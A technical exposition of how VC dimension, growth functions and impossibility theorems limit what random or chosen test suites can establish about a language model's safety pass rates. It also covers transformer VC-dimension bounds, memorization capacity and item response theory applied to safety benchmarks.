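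Take N models that are all more than ε apart and draw m prompts from D. Two given models agree on every prompt with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that agree on the whole suite is below N²e^(−εm)/2. When m is about (2/ε) ln N, this is less than 1, so at least one suite of that size separates all N models. That suite creates N groups, which means that N is at most Π(m). By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, Π(m) is at most (em/d)^d. N now appears on both sides of the inequality, but only through its logarithm on the right, and solving for it gives

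N ≤ [(4e/ε) ln(4/ε)]^d.

Haussler's longer proof removes the logarithm.

The argument also shows how large a random suite should be. About 3,170 prompts drawn from D are enough to separate 2.4 million models that are at least 0.01 apart, with 95 percent confidence. With d = 2, that many prompts can create at most about five million groups, which is only about twice the number of models.

If the VC dimension is infinite, no limit of this kind holds for every D. *A packing lemma for VCNₖ-dimension and learning high-dimensional data* (2025), which extends Haussler's result to high-dimensional data, explains why with a counting argument. Suppose H shatters n prompts and D makes them equally likely. For c below one half, at most 2^(h(c)n) patterns differ from a given one on a share c or less of the prompts, where h is the binary entropy function. Coming within c of all 2^n patterns therefore takes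 at least 2^((1 − h(c))n) models. For 520 shattered prompts and c = 0.1, that is about 2^276.

### Proving that a model never fails

A method that ignores differences smaller than ε also ignores failures rarer than ε, but some safety claims allow no failures at all. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) treats safety as a statement about every input, the kind logicians call Π₁. One violation refutes such a statement, but no finite list of passed tests covers every input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra likewise wrote in 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. If prompts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, and an evaluator could in principle try them all. Wu and colleagues proved that for some simple models, no method is much more efficient than trying them all.

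In their theorem there are 2^n possible inputs, and a circuit returns 1 on an input where it fails. The evaluator can choose each query in the light of earlier answers and can use randomness. After at most T queries, it must estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, and for every circuit in the class it must succeed with probability at least 2/3. If the class includes all circuits up to a modest size, proportional to n, no evaluator can do this when

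T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2).

The proof uses Yao's minimax principle. A randomized evaluator is a random mixture of deterministic ones, so it is enough to find one probability distribution over circuits for which every deterministic evaluator fails more than a third of the time. Wu and colleagues choose the circuit by tossing a fair coin. On heads the circuit never fails, and on tails it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs starting at a random place.

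As long as a deterministic evaluator gets only passes, its next query is fixed, so adapting to the answers doesn't help. Its queries against the circuit that never fails form a set of at most T inputs. A random block touches this set with probability at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n, which the theorem's condition keeps to about 1/4 or less. If the block misses the set, the evaluator gets only passes from both circuits and must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of M or less is wrong for the circuit with 2M + 1 failures, so the evaluator errs with probability at least about 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. An estimate above M is wrong for the circuit that never fails, which comes up half the time. In either case, the evaluator errs more than a third of the time.

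With n = 30 there are about 1.07 billion possible prompts. For M = 1,000, a block contains 2,001 failures, and the theorem covers up to 134,150 queries. The probability that these queries all miss a randomly placed block is at least 3/4. Sixty binary digits are enough to specify any block's start and end, so the evaluator can collect more than 2,000 times as many answers as the description has digits. But nearly all of those answers are passes, and each pass rules out very few blocks.

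An evaluator who knows that the failures form a block of 2,001 inputs can be certain to hit it by querying every 2,001st input, but this takes 536,602 queries. Srivastava (2026) rules out this strategy in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* by scattering the failures. A random polynomial determines which inputs fail, and each input fails with probability ε. After any run of passes, the next query still has only probability ε of hitting a failure, so m queries find one with probability at most mε, however the evaluator picks them. Srivastava's polynomials can produce every pass/fail pattern on any m inputs, so their VC dimension is at least m. The circuits in Wu and colleagues' proof have VC dimension 2, and an evaluator can miss their failures too.

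None of this contradicts VC theory, because the theory's guarantees for a small VC dimension cover only failure rates of at least ε. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) gives a sufficient number of random prompts, the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

With probability at least 1 − δ, a suite of this size is an ε-net, meaning that every model in H with a true failure rate of at least ε fails at least one of its prompts. For d = 2 and δ = 0.05, 134,150 random prompts give an ε of about 1 in 640. A model that passes them all could still fail on up to about 1.67 million of the 1.07 billion prompts, which is more than 800 times the size of a 2,001-prompt block. The formula would require about 195 million prompts to cover a block that small.

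For other classes, it is easy to prove that a model never fails. Wu and colleagues use parity functions as an example. Each model in this class has a list of positions in the input, and it fails if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. If the list is empty, the model never fails. Otherwise, changing the digit at a listed position reverses the result. Inputs that differ only at that position therefore form pairs with one failure each, so the model fails on exactly half of all inputs. The chance that such a model passes all twenty of twenty random queries is about one in a million.

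For 30-digit inputs, this class has VC dimension 30. Passing the 30 inputs with a single 1 proves that a parity model never fails, because each input tests whether one position is on the list. The table compares the parity class with the classes of length cutoffs and single runs of failures, for 2³⁰ equally likely prompts. The last column gives a number of random prompts sufficient to expose, with 95 percent confidence, every model in the class that fails at least 1 percent of prompts.

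| Class | VC dimension | Chosen prompts to prove that a model never fails | Random prompts to expose failure rates of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cutoffs | 1 | 1 | 299 |
| Parities | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| One run of failures, of any length | 2 | 1,073,741,824 | 16,551 |

If a model fails only on prompts above some length, testing the longest prompt is enough to show whether it fails at all. Runs of failures have a much smaller VC dimension than parities, yet an evaluator would have to test every prompt to rule them out, because a run might contain only one prompt. The number of tests needed depends partly on how small the set of failures can be and how freely the class allows it to be placed among the prompts. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks, including the transformers behind language models, but they have proved it only for circuits.

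### Checking whether a model belongs to the class

These savings depend on the model belonging to H. An evaluator who wrongly assumes that a model is a parity function would draw a false conclusion from its 30 passes. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, studied how many random examples it takes to check such an assumption. Their tester must accept every model in H and reject every model that differs from all members of H on at least a share ε of prompts. It isn't given D, and it must be right with probability at least 2/3 whatever D is. They compare this with learning, where the evaluator must find a model within ε of the one that produced the results. For a fixed ε, learning requires a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension, and testing almost never needs substantially more.

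Testing can need far fewer prompts. Suppose prompts have 30 yes-or-no features, one of which is whether the prompt mentions nerve agents, and H contains every model that passes all prompts that mention them. The models can behave in any way on the other 2²⁹ prompts, so H shatters those prompts and has a VC dimension of about 537 million. But to test whether a model belongs to H, the evaluator only has to look for a failure on a prompt that mentions nerve agents. For ε = 0.01, 110 random prompts are enough. The check confirms the rule about nerve agents up to an error of 1 percent and provides no information about the rest of the model's behaviour.

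Blais and colleagues explain when such savings are impossible with a second quantity, the lower VC dimension or LVC dimension. Whereas the VC dimension requires only one shattered set of its size, the LVC dimension is the largest k such that H shatters every set of k prompts. In the nerve-agent example it is 0, because no model in H can fail a prompt that mentions them. For single runs of failures, both dimensions are 2. If the two are equal on some collection of prompts at least five times as large as the VC dimension, then for small enough ε the tester needs a number of examples at least proportional to

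d / log d,

where d is the VC dimension on that collection. Testing then saves little more than a logarithmic factor over learning.

Their proof uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma in an unusual way. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each prompt passes or fails. If D covers no more prompts than the LVC dimension, some model in H matches the pattern of passes and failures, and the tester should accept. If D covers more than five times the VC dimension, the lemma implies that H can produce only a tiny share of the possible patterns. A random pattern is then almost certainly far from all of them, and the tester should reject. The two cases look much the same in a small sample, because the tester sees random passes and failures with few repeated prompts. To tell them apart, it must in effect estimate how many different prompts D covers, which takes nearly as many examples as there are prompts.

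By this result, testing whether a model is a half-space over n features takes at least on the order of n/log n examples, compared with about n for learning one. For models that fail on up to k separate runs of prompts, testing takes at least on the order of k/log k examples when D is unknown, but on the order of √k are enough when D is known. Blais and colleagues also found two natural classes for which testing needs polynomially fewer examples than learning even when D is unknown. The first contains models whose results depend on only k of the features. The second contains monotone models, in which adding a feature to a prompt never turns a pass into a failure.

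## How the growth function bounds the gap between measured and true pass rates

For a list of N models, the guarantee came from adding up N small probabilities of error. When H is infinite, an evaluator can't directly add up one probability for each pass/fail pattern instead, because two models with the same pattern on the suite can have very different true pass rates. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem by comparing the suite with a second, imaginary one.

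### The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality

Suppose an evaluator fixes a class H and then draws m prompts independently from D. The probability that at least one model in H has a measured pass rate more than ε away from its true pass rate is at most

4 Π(2m) e^(−mε²/8).

The bound holds for every D. If it is no larger than δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two rates are within ε of each other for all models in H at once. Learning theorists call this uniform convergence. The guarantee therefore still applies if a developer picks a model from H after seeing the results, as it does with a list of N models.

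The proof begins with the imaginary suite, another m independent prompts from D. Suppose that some model in H has a gap of more than ε on the real suite, and pick one such model. The choice depends only on the real suite, so the imaginary suite is independent of the chosen model. The model's pass rate on the imaginary suite has variance at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality (the probability of being more than t from the mean is at most the variance divided by t²), this pass rate differs from the true one by more than ε/2 with probability at most 1/(mε²). This is at most one half if m is at least 2/ε², or 800 prompts for ε = 0.05. For smaller suites the theorem's bound is above 1, so the theorem holds trivially.

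When the model's pass rate on the real suite is more than ε from the true rate, its rate on the imaginary suite is within ε/2 of the true rate at least half the time. The two measured rates then differ by more than ε/2. So the probability of a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that some model's pass rates on the two suites differ by more than ε/2. This second probability involves only results on 2m prompts, and the growth function bounds how many different pass/fail patterns the models can produce on them.

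We pair each prompt in the real suite with one in the imaginary suite, then toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the two prompts if it lands heads. Because all 2m prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, the swaps don't change the probability of a large difference. So it is enough to bound this probability over the coin tosses for every fixed set of 2m prompts.

On those 2m prompts, the models in H produce at most Π(2m) patterns. Two models with the same pattern have the same pass rates on both suites for every outcome of the coin flips. We can therefore treat H as a list of at most Π(2m) models, and the probability that at least one of them has a large difference between its two pass rates is at most Π(2m) times the largest such probability for a single pattern.

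For a single pattern, a pair whose results agree adds nothing to the difference between the pass rates, and a pair whose results disagree adds 1/m or −1/m, depending on the coin. The difference is therefore an average of m independent terms, each between −1 and 1 with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average is more than ε/2 from zero is at most 2e^(−mε²/8). Multiplying by Π(2m), and by 2 for the switch to an imaginary suite, gives the theorem.

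Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, also use random swaps. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead shuffled all 2m prompts and omitted the estimate for a single pattern, calling it a simple but long computation. *A second look at the theory of generalization*, a set of lecture notes, supplies that estimate using a version of Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement and gets the same constants.

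### Where the proof needs its assumptions

Both the Chebyshev estimate and the swaps require prompts to be drawn independently. If the suite consists of families of paraphrases, the variance of a model's pass rate across suites can be much larger than 1/(4m). Swapping one prompt without its paraphrases would also create a suite that the evaluator could never have drawn.

The swaps also require that H not depend on the suite. If an evaluator sees the earlier model that refuses only the suite's 520 prompts and then declares that H contains only that model, Π(2m) = 1 and the resulting tight guarantee is false. The developer would have trained a different model if the suite had contained different prompts, so swapping prompts changes H as well.

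To cover this developer, a class fixed in advance must contain such a memorizing model for every suite of 520 prompts. These models shatter every set of 520 prompts, as long as there are enough other prompts to fill out their lists. The bound is then far above 1, so it is vacuous (true but uninformative).

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* adds a technical condition that excludes certain pathological classes on continuous domains. Evaluators can ignore it because the set of text prompts is countable, and every class on a countable set satisfies the condition.

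### Polynomial and exponential growth

If H has a finite VC dimension d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits Π(2m) to (2em/d)^d for suites of at least d/2 prompts. The bound becomes

4 (2em/d)^d e^(−mε²/8),

and its natural logarithm is

ln 4 + d ln(2em/d) − mε²/8.

The number of patterns contributes a term that grows only with the logarithm of m, while the last term falls in proportion to m, so the last term is larger in magnitude once the suite is large enough.

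The bound may become small only when the number of prompts is very large. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, it first rises to about 4.6 × 10³⁸ at 32,000 prompts, then falls below 1 at about 397,500 and reaches 0.05 at about 408,000. At that size, the lemma allows 2.9 × 10⁵³ patterns on the two suites together, but each has a probability of at most about 9 × 10⁻⁵⁶ of showing too large a difference. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001, increases the requirement only to about 421,500 prompts.

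One fixed model needs 738 prompts for the same ε and δ, so the class needs about 553 times as many. A factor of 16 comes from the method of proof. The proof halves ε to allow for sampling error in the imaginary suite, which multiplies the number of prompts by four. It also compares two random pass rates, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for one model compares a random rate with a fixed one, and this multiplies the number by four again. The remaining factor of about 35 comes almost entirely from the number of patterns.

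If d is infinite, Π(2m) = 4^m and the bound becomes 4 · 4^m e^(−mε²/8). Since ε is at most 1, the bound exceeds 1 for every m and grows as the suite gets larger.

A better proof could not restore the guarantee, because there are counterexamples. Suppose H shatters a set of 52,000 prompts and D is uniform over them. Whichever 520 prompts the evaluator draws, H contains a model that passes all of them and fails all the others in the set. That model's measured pass rate is 100 percent, but its true pass rate is at most 1 percent. If d is infinite, the same construction works for a suite of any size.

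This example depends on its choice of D, and the gap can be smaller under other distributions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also showed that uniform convergence occurs under a particular D if and only if the entropy of the class divided by m tends to zero as m grows. They define this entropy as the average, over random draws of m prompts from D, of the base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns that H produces on them.

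Even a class of infinite VC dimension can satisfy this condition. If D covers only a thousand different prompts, there are at most 2^1,000 patterns, so the entropy stays at or below 1,000 as m grows. This helps the evaluator only after drawing far more than a thousand prompts, and by then the suite contains most of the prompts D can produce.

### The sharp rate and its lower bound

The figure of 408,000 reflects the 1971 proof as much as the problem itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the sharp result, in which the number of prompts needed for uniform convergence under every D is of order

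(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

The required suite size lies between two constant multiples of this expression, and the constants are the same for all classes. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the expression is about 5,200, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so 5,200 can't be used as a suite size.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality leads to a requirement with d ln(1/ε) in place of d. The extra logarithm arises because the proof adds up the probabilities of error for all patterns as if the errors never overlapped. Patterns that differ on only a few prompts have nearly the same pass rates, so when the measured rate for one is far from its true rate, the other's usually is too. Chaining makes use of this overlap by approximating each model with a series of increasingly fine lists, much like the coverings in Haussler's theorem. The finer lists are longer, but neighbouring models on them differ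 on fewer prompts, which offsets the extra length enough to remove the logarithm.

Li, Long and Srinivasan proved a more general upper bound, for a variant of relative error, in *Improved bounds on the sample complexity of learning*, and showed that it is within a constant factor of the best possible. Csikós and Mustafa (2020) later gave a self-contained proof of this result in *Optimal Approximations Made Easy*.

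For length cutoffs, the original inequality greatly overstates the number of prompts needed. Their growth function is m + 1, so the bound is 4(2m + 1)e^(−mε²/8), which takes about 50,900 prompts to fall to 0.05. But the pass rate of a cutoff model is the share of prompts up to a certain length, so uniform convergence here means that the distribution of lengths in the suite is close to that in D. Pascal Massart proved a sharp inequality for this problem in 1990, with a right-hand side of 2e^(−2mε²), the same as for one model. With this inequality, 738 prompts are enough for all cutoffs at once.

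For other classes, the dependence on d is real. Suppose that H shatters d prompts and D makes them equally likely. In a suite of m draws, each prompt appears m/d times on average, but some appear more often by chance. H contains a model that passes exactly the prompts that appeared more often than average. Using the normal approximation, its measured pass rate exceeds its true pass rate by an average of about

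0.4 √((d − 1)/m).

Bringing this average down to ε takes about 0.16(d − 1)/ε² prompts. For d = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 570 prompts, and the gap would exceed 0.05 roughly half the time. With 1,000 prompts, it would exceed 0.05 about 10 percent of the time. The number of prompts needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence under every D is therefore between 1,000 and 408,000 when d is 10. When d is 10,000, it is above 630,000, and a better proof could not lower it below that.

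According to *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021), a lower bound of the sharp order applies to every class when the draws are independent. This includes length cutoffs, because the sharp rate at d = 1 is already the rate for a single model. For each class, some distribution makes the requirement this large, though the evaluator's actual D may be easier.

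### Clean and nearly clean results

Detecting that a model fails at least 5 percent of prompts takes less data than estimating its failure rate to within 5 percentage points. An evaluator who only wants to interpret perfect scores needs the suite to be an ε-net, meaning that every model in H with a true failure rate of ε or more fails at least one prompt in the suite. Haussler and Emo Welzl introduced ε-nets in 1987 for problems in computational geometry. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* extended their argument to arbitrary probability distributions.

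The proof again uses an imaginary second suite. If the real suite is not an ε-net, some model with a true failure rate of at least ε passes all m of its prompts. When m is at least 2/ε, that model fails εm/2 or more of the imaginary prompts with probability above one half. The coins must then leave every one of these failures in the imaginary suite. Each failure has an even chance of staying there, so the probability for one pattern is at most 2^(−εm/2). Counting patterns as before, the probability that the suite is not an ε-net is at most

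2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

The exponent contains ε instead of the ε² in the inequality for arbitrary results, which makes the bound much tighter when ε is small. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the simplified formula from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* gives about 12,800 prompts, compared with 59 for one fixed model. Solving the inequality directly, with the Sauer–Shelah bound for Π(2m), reduces the 12,800 to about 4,750.

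A simple class shows why a few dozen prompts can't be enough. Suppose D consists of 200 equally likely prompts and H contains every model that fails at most ten of them, so that d = 10. After 600 random draws, about ten prompts have typically not appeared. H contains a model that fails only those ten, and it gets a perfect score despite a true failure rate of 5 percent. By the same argument, with d/ε equally likely prompts, the evaluator needs about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) draws.

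The logarithm in this requirement is therefore unavoidable for some classes. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it for the related problem of learning from examples that some member of the class fits perfectly. But a learner can choose which rule to output, even one outside H, while an evaluator who wants to trust every perfect score in H cannot.

Many safety results are nearly clean, with a handful of failures. An appendix to *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* covers this case with a theorem of Vapnik's on relative errors. It bounds the probability that some model in H has a true failure rate p above ε but a measured failure rate of p/2 or less. That probability is below

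8 Π(2m) e^(−εm/16).

For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 33,000 prompts are enough to conclude that any model in H with a measured failure rate of at most 2.5 percent has a true failure rate of at most 5 percent. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality requires 408,000 prompts because it also covers models that fail half the time.

The table shows how many random prompts are enough when ε = δ = 0.05. The middle column uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality for classes and Hoeffding's inequality for one model. The last column uses the simplified ε-net formula for classes and the exact calculation for one model.

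| Models covered | Pass rate within 0.05 | Failure rate below 0.05 after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | 738 | 59 |
| Class with d = 1 | 54,300 | 1,284 |
| Class with d = 10 | 408,000 | 12,836 |
| Class with d = 100 | 3.9 million | 128,358 |
| Class with d = 10,000 | 393 million | 12.8 million |

### A trial on random software tests

Software testers face a similar problem when they run a program on random inputs and must decide when to stop. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the clean-result argument to calculate a stopping point in advance. The method records only which statements of the code each test executes, which avoids the difficulty of describing everything the program might do.

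After some tests, a tester can write down a rule that lists the statements every test has executed and those that no test has executed. A program with n statements has 3^n possible rules, because each statement can be on either list or on neither. A rule that new tests would contradict with probability above ε survives m tests with probability at most e^(−εm). Adding this up over all 3^n rules gives the number of tests,

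m = (n ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the version for finite classes, which Walkinshaw and colleagues expect to give much smaller numbers than the VC dimension would. The tester can calculate it by counting the statements, without running anything or analysing the code.

Their worked example is a short program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. It has 16 blocks of code, and with ε = δ = 0.1 the formula gives 199 tests. When each side was a random whole number from 1 to 10, the line for equilateral triangles first ran on test 112. If the sides range from 1 to 100, the formula still gives 199 tests, but only one random input in 10,000 is equilateral, so those tests would miss that line about 98 percent of the time. The formula's guarantee is about how likely a new test is to reach code that earlier tests missed, and a line that almost no input reaches hardly affects that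 probability.

In a larger trial, Walkinshaw and colleagues generated random tests for 7,198 Java classes, which are self-contained units of code. They set ε and δ to 0.1 and compared running the calculated number of tests with running twice as many, repeating each comparison with ten random seeds. They left out 335 classes whose tests crashed, timed out or ran out of memory. For 99.7 percent of the rest, doubling the number of tests increased the share of executed statements by no more than ten percentage points. The 22 exceptions were mostly larger, with a median of 129 statements versus 14 for the others.

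They also tested an autonomous driving system in CARLA, a driving simulator in which a single run can take several minutes. They had 2,400 runs and used ε = 0.2. For each of 32 code files, they took 50 random samples of the calculated size, between 248 and 1,199 runs, and compared the samples' coverage with that of all 2,400 runs. The median sample coverage matched the full coverage to the nearest percentage point for 31 files and was one point lower for the other.

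These results show that the calculated number of tests was usually large enough for coverage to level off, but they are a fairly weak test. Most of the Java classes were tiny, and a comparison with twice as many tests can't reveal code that both sets missed. Walkinshaw and colleagues also treat ε as a share of the program's statements, whereas the theorem limits the probability that a new test contradicts the rule. If most of a program's code runs only under a rare condition, tests could miss that code without violating the theorem. Walkinshaw and colleagues suspect that such conditions explain the 22 exceptions.

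The theorem does not guarantee correctness, because a test can execute a faulty statement without producing a wrong result, and the calculation does not use test results. To check whether coverage was associated with finding faults, Walkinshaw and colleagues planted artificial faults in the Java classes and measured the share that the tests exposed. Doubling the number of tests changed this share by less than ten percentage points in 99.6 percent of classes. This suggests that more tests of the same kind would expose few additional faults, but many faults could remain.

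The guarantee also requires a fixed distribution of inputs, so it does not cover methods that choose new tests based on earlier ones. Even with a fixed distribution, this kind of code coverage would be nearly useless for a language model, because a standard transformer runs essentially the same code for every prompt and one harmless request could execute almost all of it.

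## How large the VC dimension of language models is, and how varied their answers are

To apply these bounds to a language model, an evaluator has to choose H. One natural choice is every model that a given architecture can produce, one for each setting of the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Developers settle the architecture before they tune the model, so this H doesn't depend on the suite, and it contains every version that further training could produce. Its VC dimension is probably in the billions. Existing models' answers vary much less than that figure would allow, so a far smaller class might describe them.

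### Transformers with exact weights

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention first updates each list with information from other lists, and a feed-forward network then transforms each list separately.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied transformers with W weights, L layers, prompts of T tokens and a single yes-or-no output. They proved that the VC dimension is at most of order

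LW log(TW).

They also proved that, for each size, some architecture has a VC dimension of at least order LW log(TW/L). The two expressions are close, but neither has an explicit constant.

The proof of the upper bound counts the pass/fail patterns on N fixed prompts as the weights vary. Some operations in the network act as switches. A feed-forward unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Attention, in the simplified "hard" form that Yang and colleagues analyse, uses only the position with the highest attention score. As long as no switch changes, the final score of each prompt is a polynomial in the weights. The switches also depend on the signs of polynomials, so the proof counts the sign patterns these polynomials can produce.

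With a single weight, m polynomials of degree D have at most mD zeros between them. The zeros cut the line into at most mD + 1 intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. A sine wave has infinitely many zeros, which is how the one-parameter class of sine waves could shatter sets of every size. For W weights and at least W polynomials, a theorem that Hugh Warren proved in 1968 limits the number of sign patterns to

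2(2emD/W)^W.

Yang and colleagues apply this theorem layer by layer. For each position, attention compares the scores of every pair of positions, which takes up to about NWT³ polynomials per layer. Each layer can therefore split a region of weight space into at most (NT³L)^W smaller ones, up to constants in the base and the exponent. After L layers, the logarithm of the number of regions is at most of order LW log(NTL), and the final pass/fail results add only a smaller term. If the class shatters the N prompts, there are 2^N patterns, so N is at most of order LW log(NTL). Since N appears on the right only inside a logarithm, solving for N gives the bound.

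The lower bound comes from a transformer built to use its prompt as a lookup table. The positions in an 8,192-token prompt cover every combination of twelve binary digits. A single weight stores 32 of these positions, one for each of 32 layers, and attention moves to each in turn. Each stored position sets the results on twelve prompts independently of one another, so one weight controls 32 × 12 = 384 results.

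This construction needs exact arithmetic because a single weight has to store all 32 positions, which take up 32 × 14 = 448 binary digits. The prompts are lists of numbers designed for the construction, and the theorem shows only that one specially built architecture has such a large VC dimension. A commercial model's architecture could have a smaller one.

Real transformers use softmax attention, which mixes information from all positions in proportions calculated with exponentials. The final score is therefore not a polynomial, even between switches, so Warren's theorem doesn't apply. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a softmax transformer grows at most like T⁴, with a constant that depends on the architecture. The proof uses a theorem of Askold Khovanskii about equations that contain exponentials.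 Each pair of positions contributes an exponential, so the number of exponentials grows like T², and Khovanskii's bound depends on the square of that number.

Their lower bound is only proportional to T. The proof uses prompts made of two symbols and a transformer whose output depends on how many times one of them appears. Changing the numbers that mark each token's position can make the transformer give any desired result for each count. There are T + 1 possible counts, so the class shatters T + 1 prompts. The true rate of growth could lie anywhere between T and T⁴. Dooley and colleagues also proved that a transformer can make only limited use of infinite precision. For example, if a prompt contains a real number, no trained transformer can read out a digit whose place in that number grows faster than T⁴.

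These theorems all concern a single output, while a judge marks a whole response. Yang and colleagues extend their upper bound to whether a generated text exactly matches a reference text. This adds only logarithms of the text's length and the vocabulary size. But a judge accepts many different refusals, so a pass on a safety suite is a more complicated event than an exact match.

### An 8-billion-weight model and its 16-bit limit

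For a model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and 8,192 tokens, LW log₂(TW) is about 1.2 × 10¹³, almost 1,500 times the number of weights. The bound is this figure times an unknown constant. For softmax attention, T⁴ alone is 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

A simpler argument gives a better limit. If each weight takes 16 bits, the model has 16 × 8 billion = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. There are at most 2 to that power different settings, and since the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size,

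d ≤ 1.28 × 10¹¹.

This bound is about 92 times lower than 1.2 × 10¹³ and has no unknown constant. It holds for softmax attention, responses of any length and any judge, as long as every model in H uses the same software, response settings and judge.

Even this limit is far too high to give a useful guarantee for a safety suite of a few thousand prompts. For 5,067 prompts, the combined size of eight suites described below, the formula for a finite class guarantees at 95 percent confidence only that every model's measured and true pass rates are within about 2,960 of each other. That is vacuous, because two rates can't differ by more than 1. The guaranteed error first drops below 1 at about 44 billion prompts and reaches 0.05 at about 1.8 × 10¹³. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality is also vacuous for a suite this small, because with d this large it must allow for all 2^(2m) patterns on the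 real and imaginary suites.

A high upper limit on d doesn't prove that d is high, but experiments on memorization suggest that it is. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a trained model can compress the sequences only if it has stored information about them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so training leaves most of the available bits unused.

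*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per weight, for networks that learned random labels. Learning random labels is closer to shattering, which also requires a class to match arbitrary labels. Training can test only a few of the 2^m possible patterns on m prompts, but a lower bound on the VC dimension doesn't require producing all of them. If a class can produce more than half, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that its VC dimension is at least m/2.

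| Basis of the estimate | Figure for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|
| LW log₂(TW), constant ignored | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit limit | 1.28 × 10¹¹ |
| Random tokens, 3.6 bits per weight | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Random labels, 0.78 bits per weight | 6.3 × 10⁹ |

The last two rows are extrapolations from much smaller models, and they measure stored information, which is only a rough guide to d. But even the lower figure is about 550,000 times the size of SafetyBench, a large safety suite with 11,435 prompts.

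Small modifications to a model may be enough to fit a whole suite. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that adapters store between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained weight. The smallest adapter had about 12,000 weights and stored roughly 29,000 bits, while a pass/fail pattern on 5,067 prompts takes only 5,067 bits. This suggests that such an adapter could produce almost any pattern on the suite, but doesn't prove it, because the paper measured storage of random tokens, which is a different task from passing and failing chosen prompts.

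### Why a vacuous bound is not evidence of bad generalization

We can't tell from a vacuous bound how likely it is that some model in H has a large gap between its two pass rates. H includes every setting of the weights. Most settings produce gibberish, and some pass only the prompts in the suite. The calculation doesn't account for how likely a training run is to reach any of these settings.

The same architecture can memorize or generalize, depending on its training. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models stored individual examples until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that carried over to new text. Their VC dimension did not change. If developers finish a model before the evaluator draws the prompts, 738 prompts are enough to estimate its pass rate to within 0.05, however large the VC dimension is.

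If developers choose or tune a model after seeing results, a useful guarantee for it needs more information than the architecture provides. Description-length bounds, for example, use how short a description of the chosen model can be. Evaluators could also use a smaller H that contains only models that behave like the ones developers build, and they can look for signs of such a class in the results of existing models.

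### What existing models answer

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight evaluation suites on up to 192 language models. The suites tested whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look harmful, and are truthful. After removing prompts that no model answered or on which all models had the same result, they had 5,067 prompts left.

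Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it describes how students of different abilities perform on questions of different difficulty. Here, the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. The probability that a model with ability θ passes a prompt is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where b is the prompt's difficulty, a is its discrimination and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At θ = b the model passes half the time. A larger a makes the change from failing to passing more abrupt.

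Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each suite. This gave eight estimates for each of the 134 models with complete results. They then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations between suites. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69 percent and three 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models with high refusal strictness did well on suites of harmful requests but badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing harmless requests lowers the score.

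Because the suites overlap so much, short tests can replace long ones. An adaptive test selects each prompt based on the model's earlier results. On three of the suites, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated the full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random prompts, and the resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage fades as tests get longer, and with 50 prompts, random selection estimated the score at least as well on five of the eight suites.

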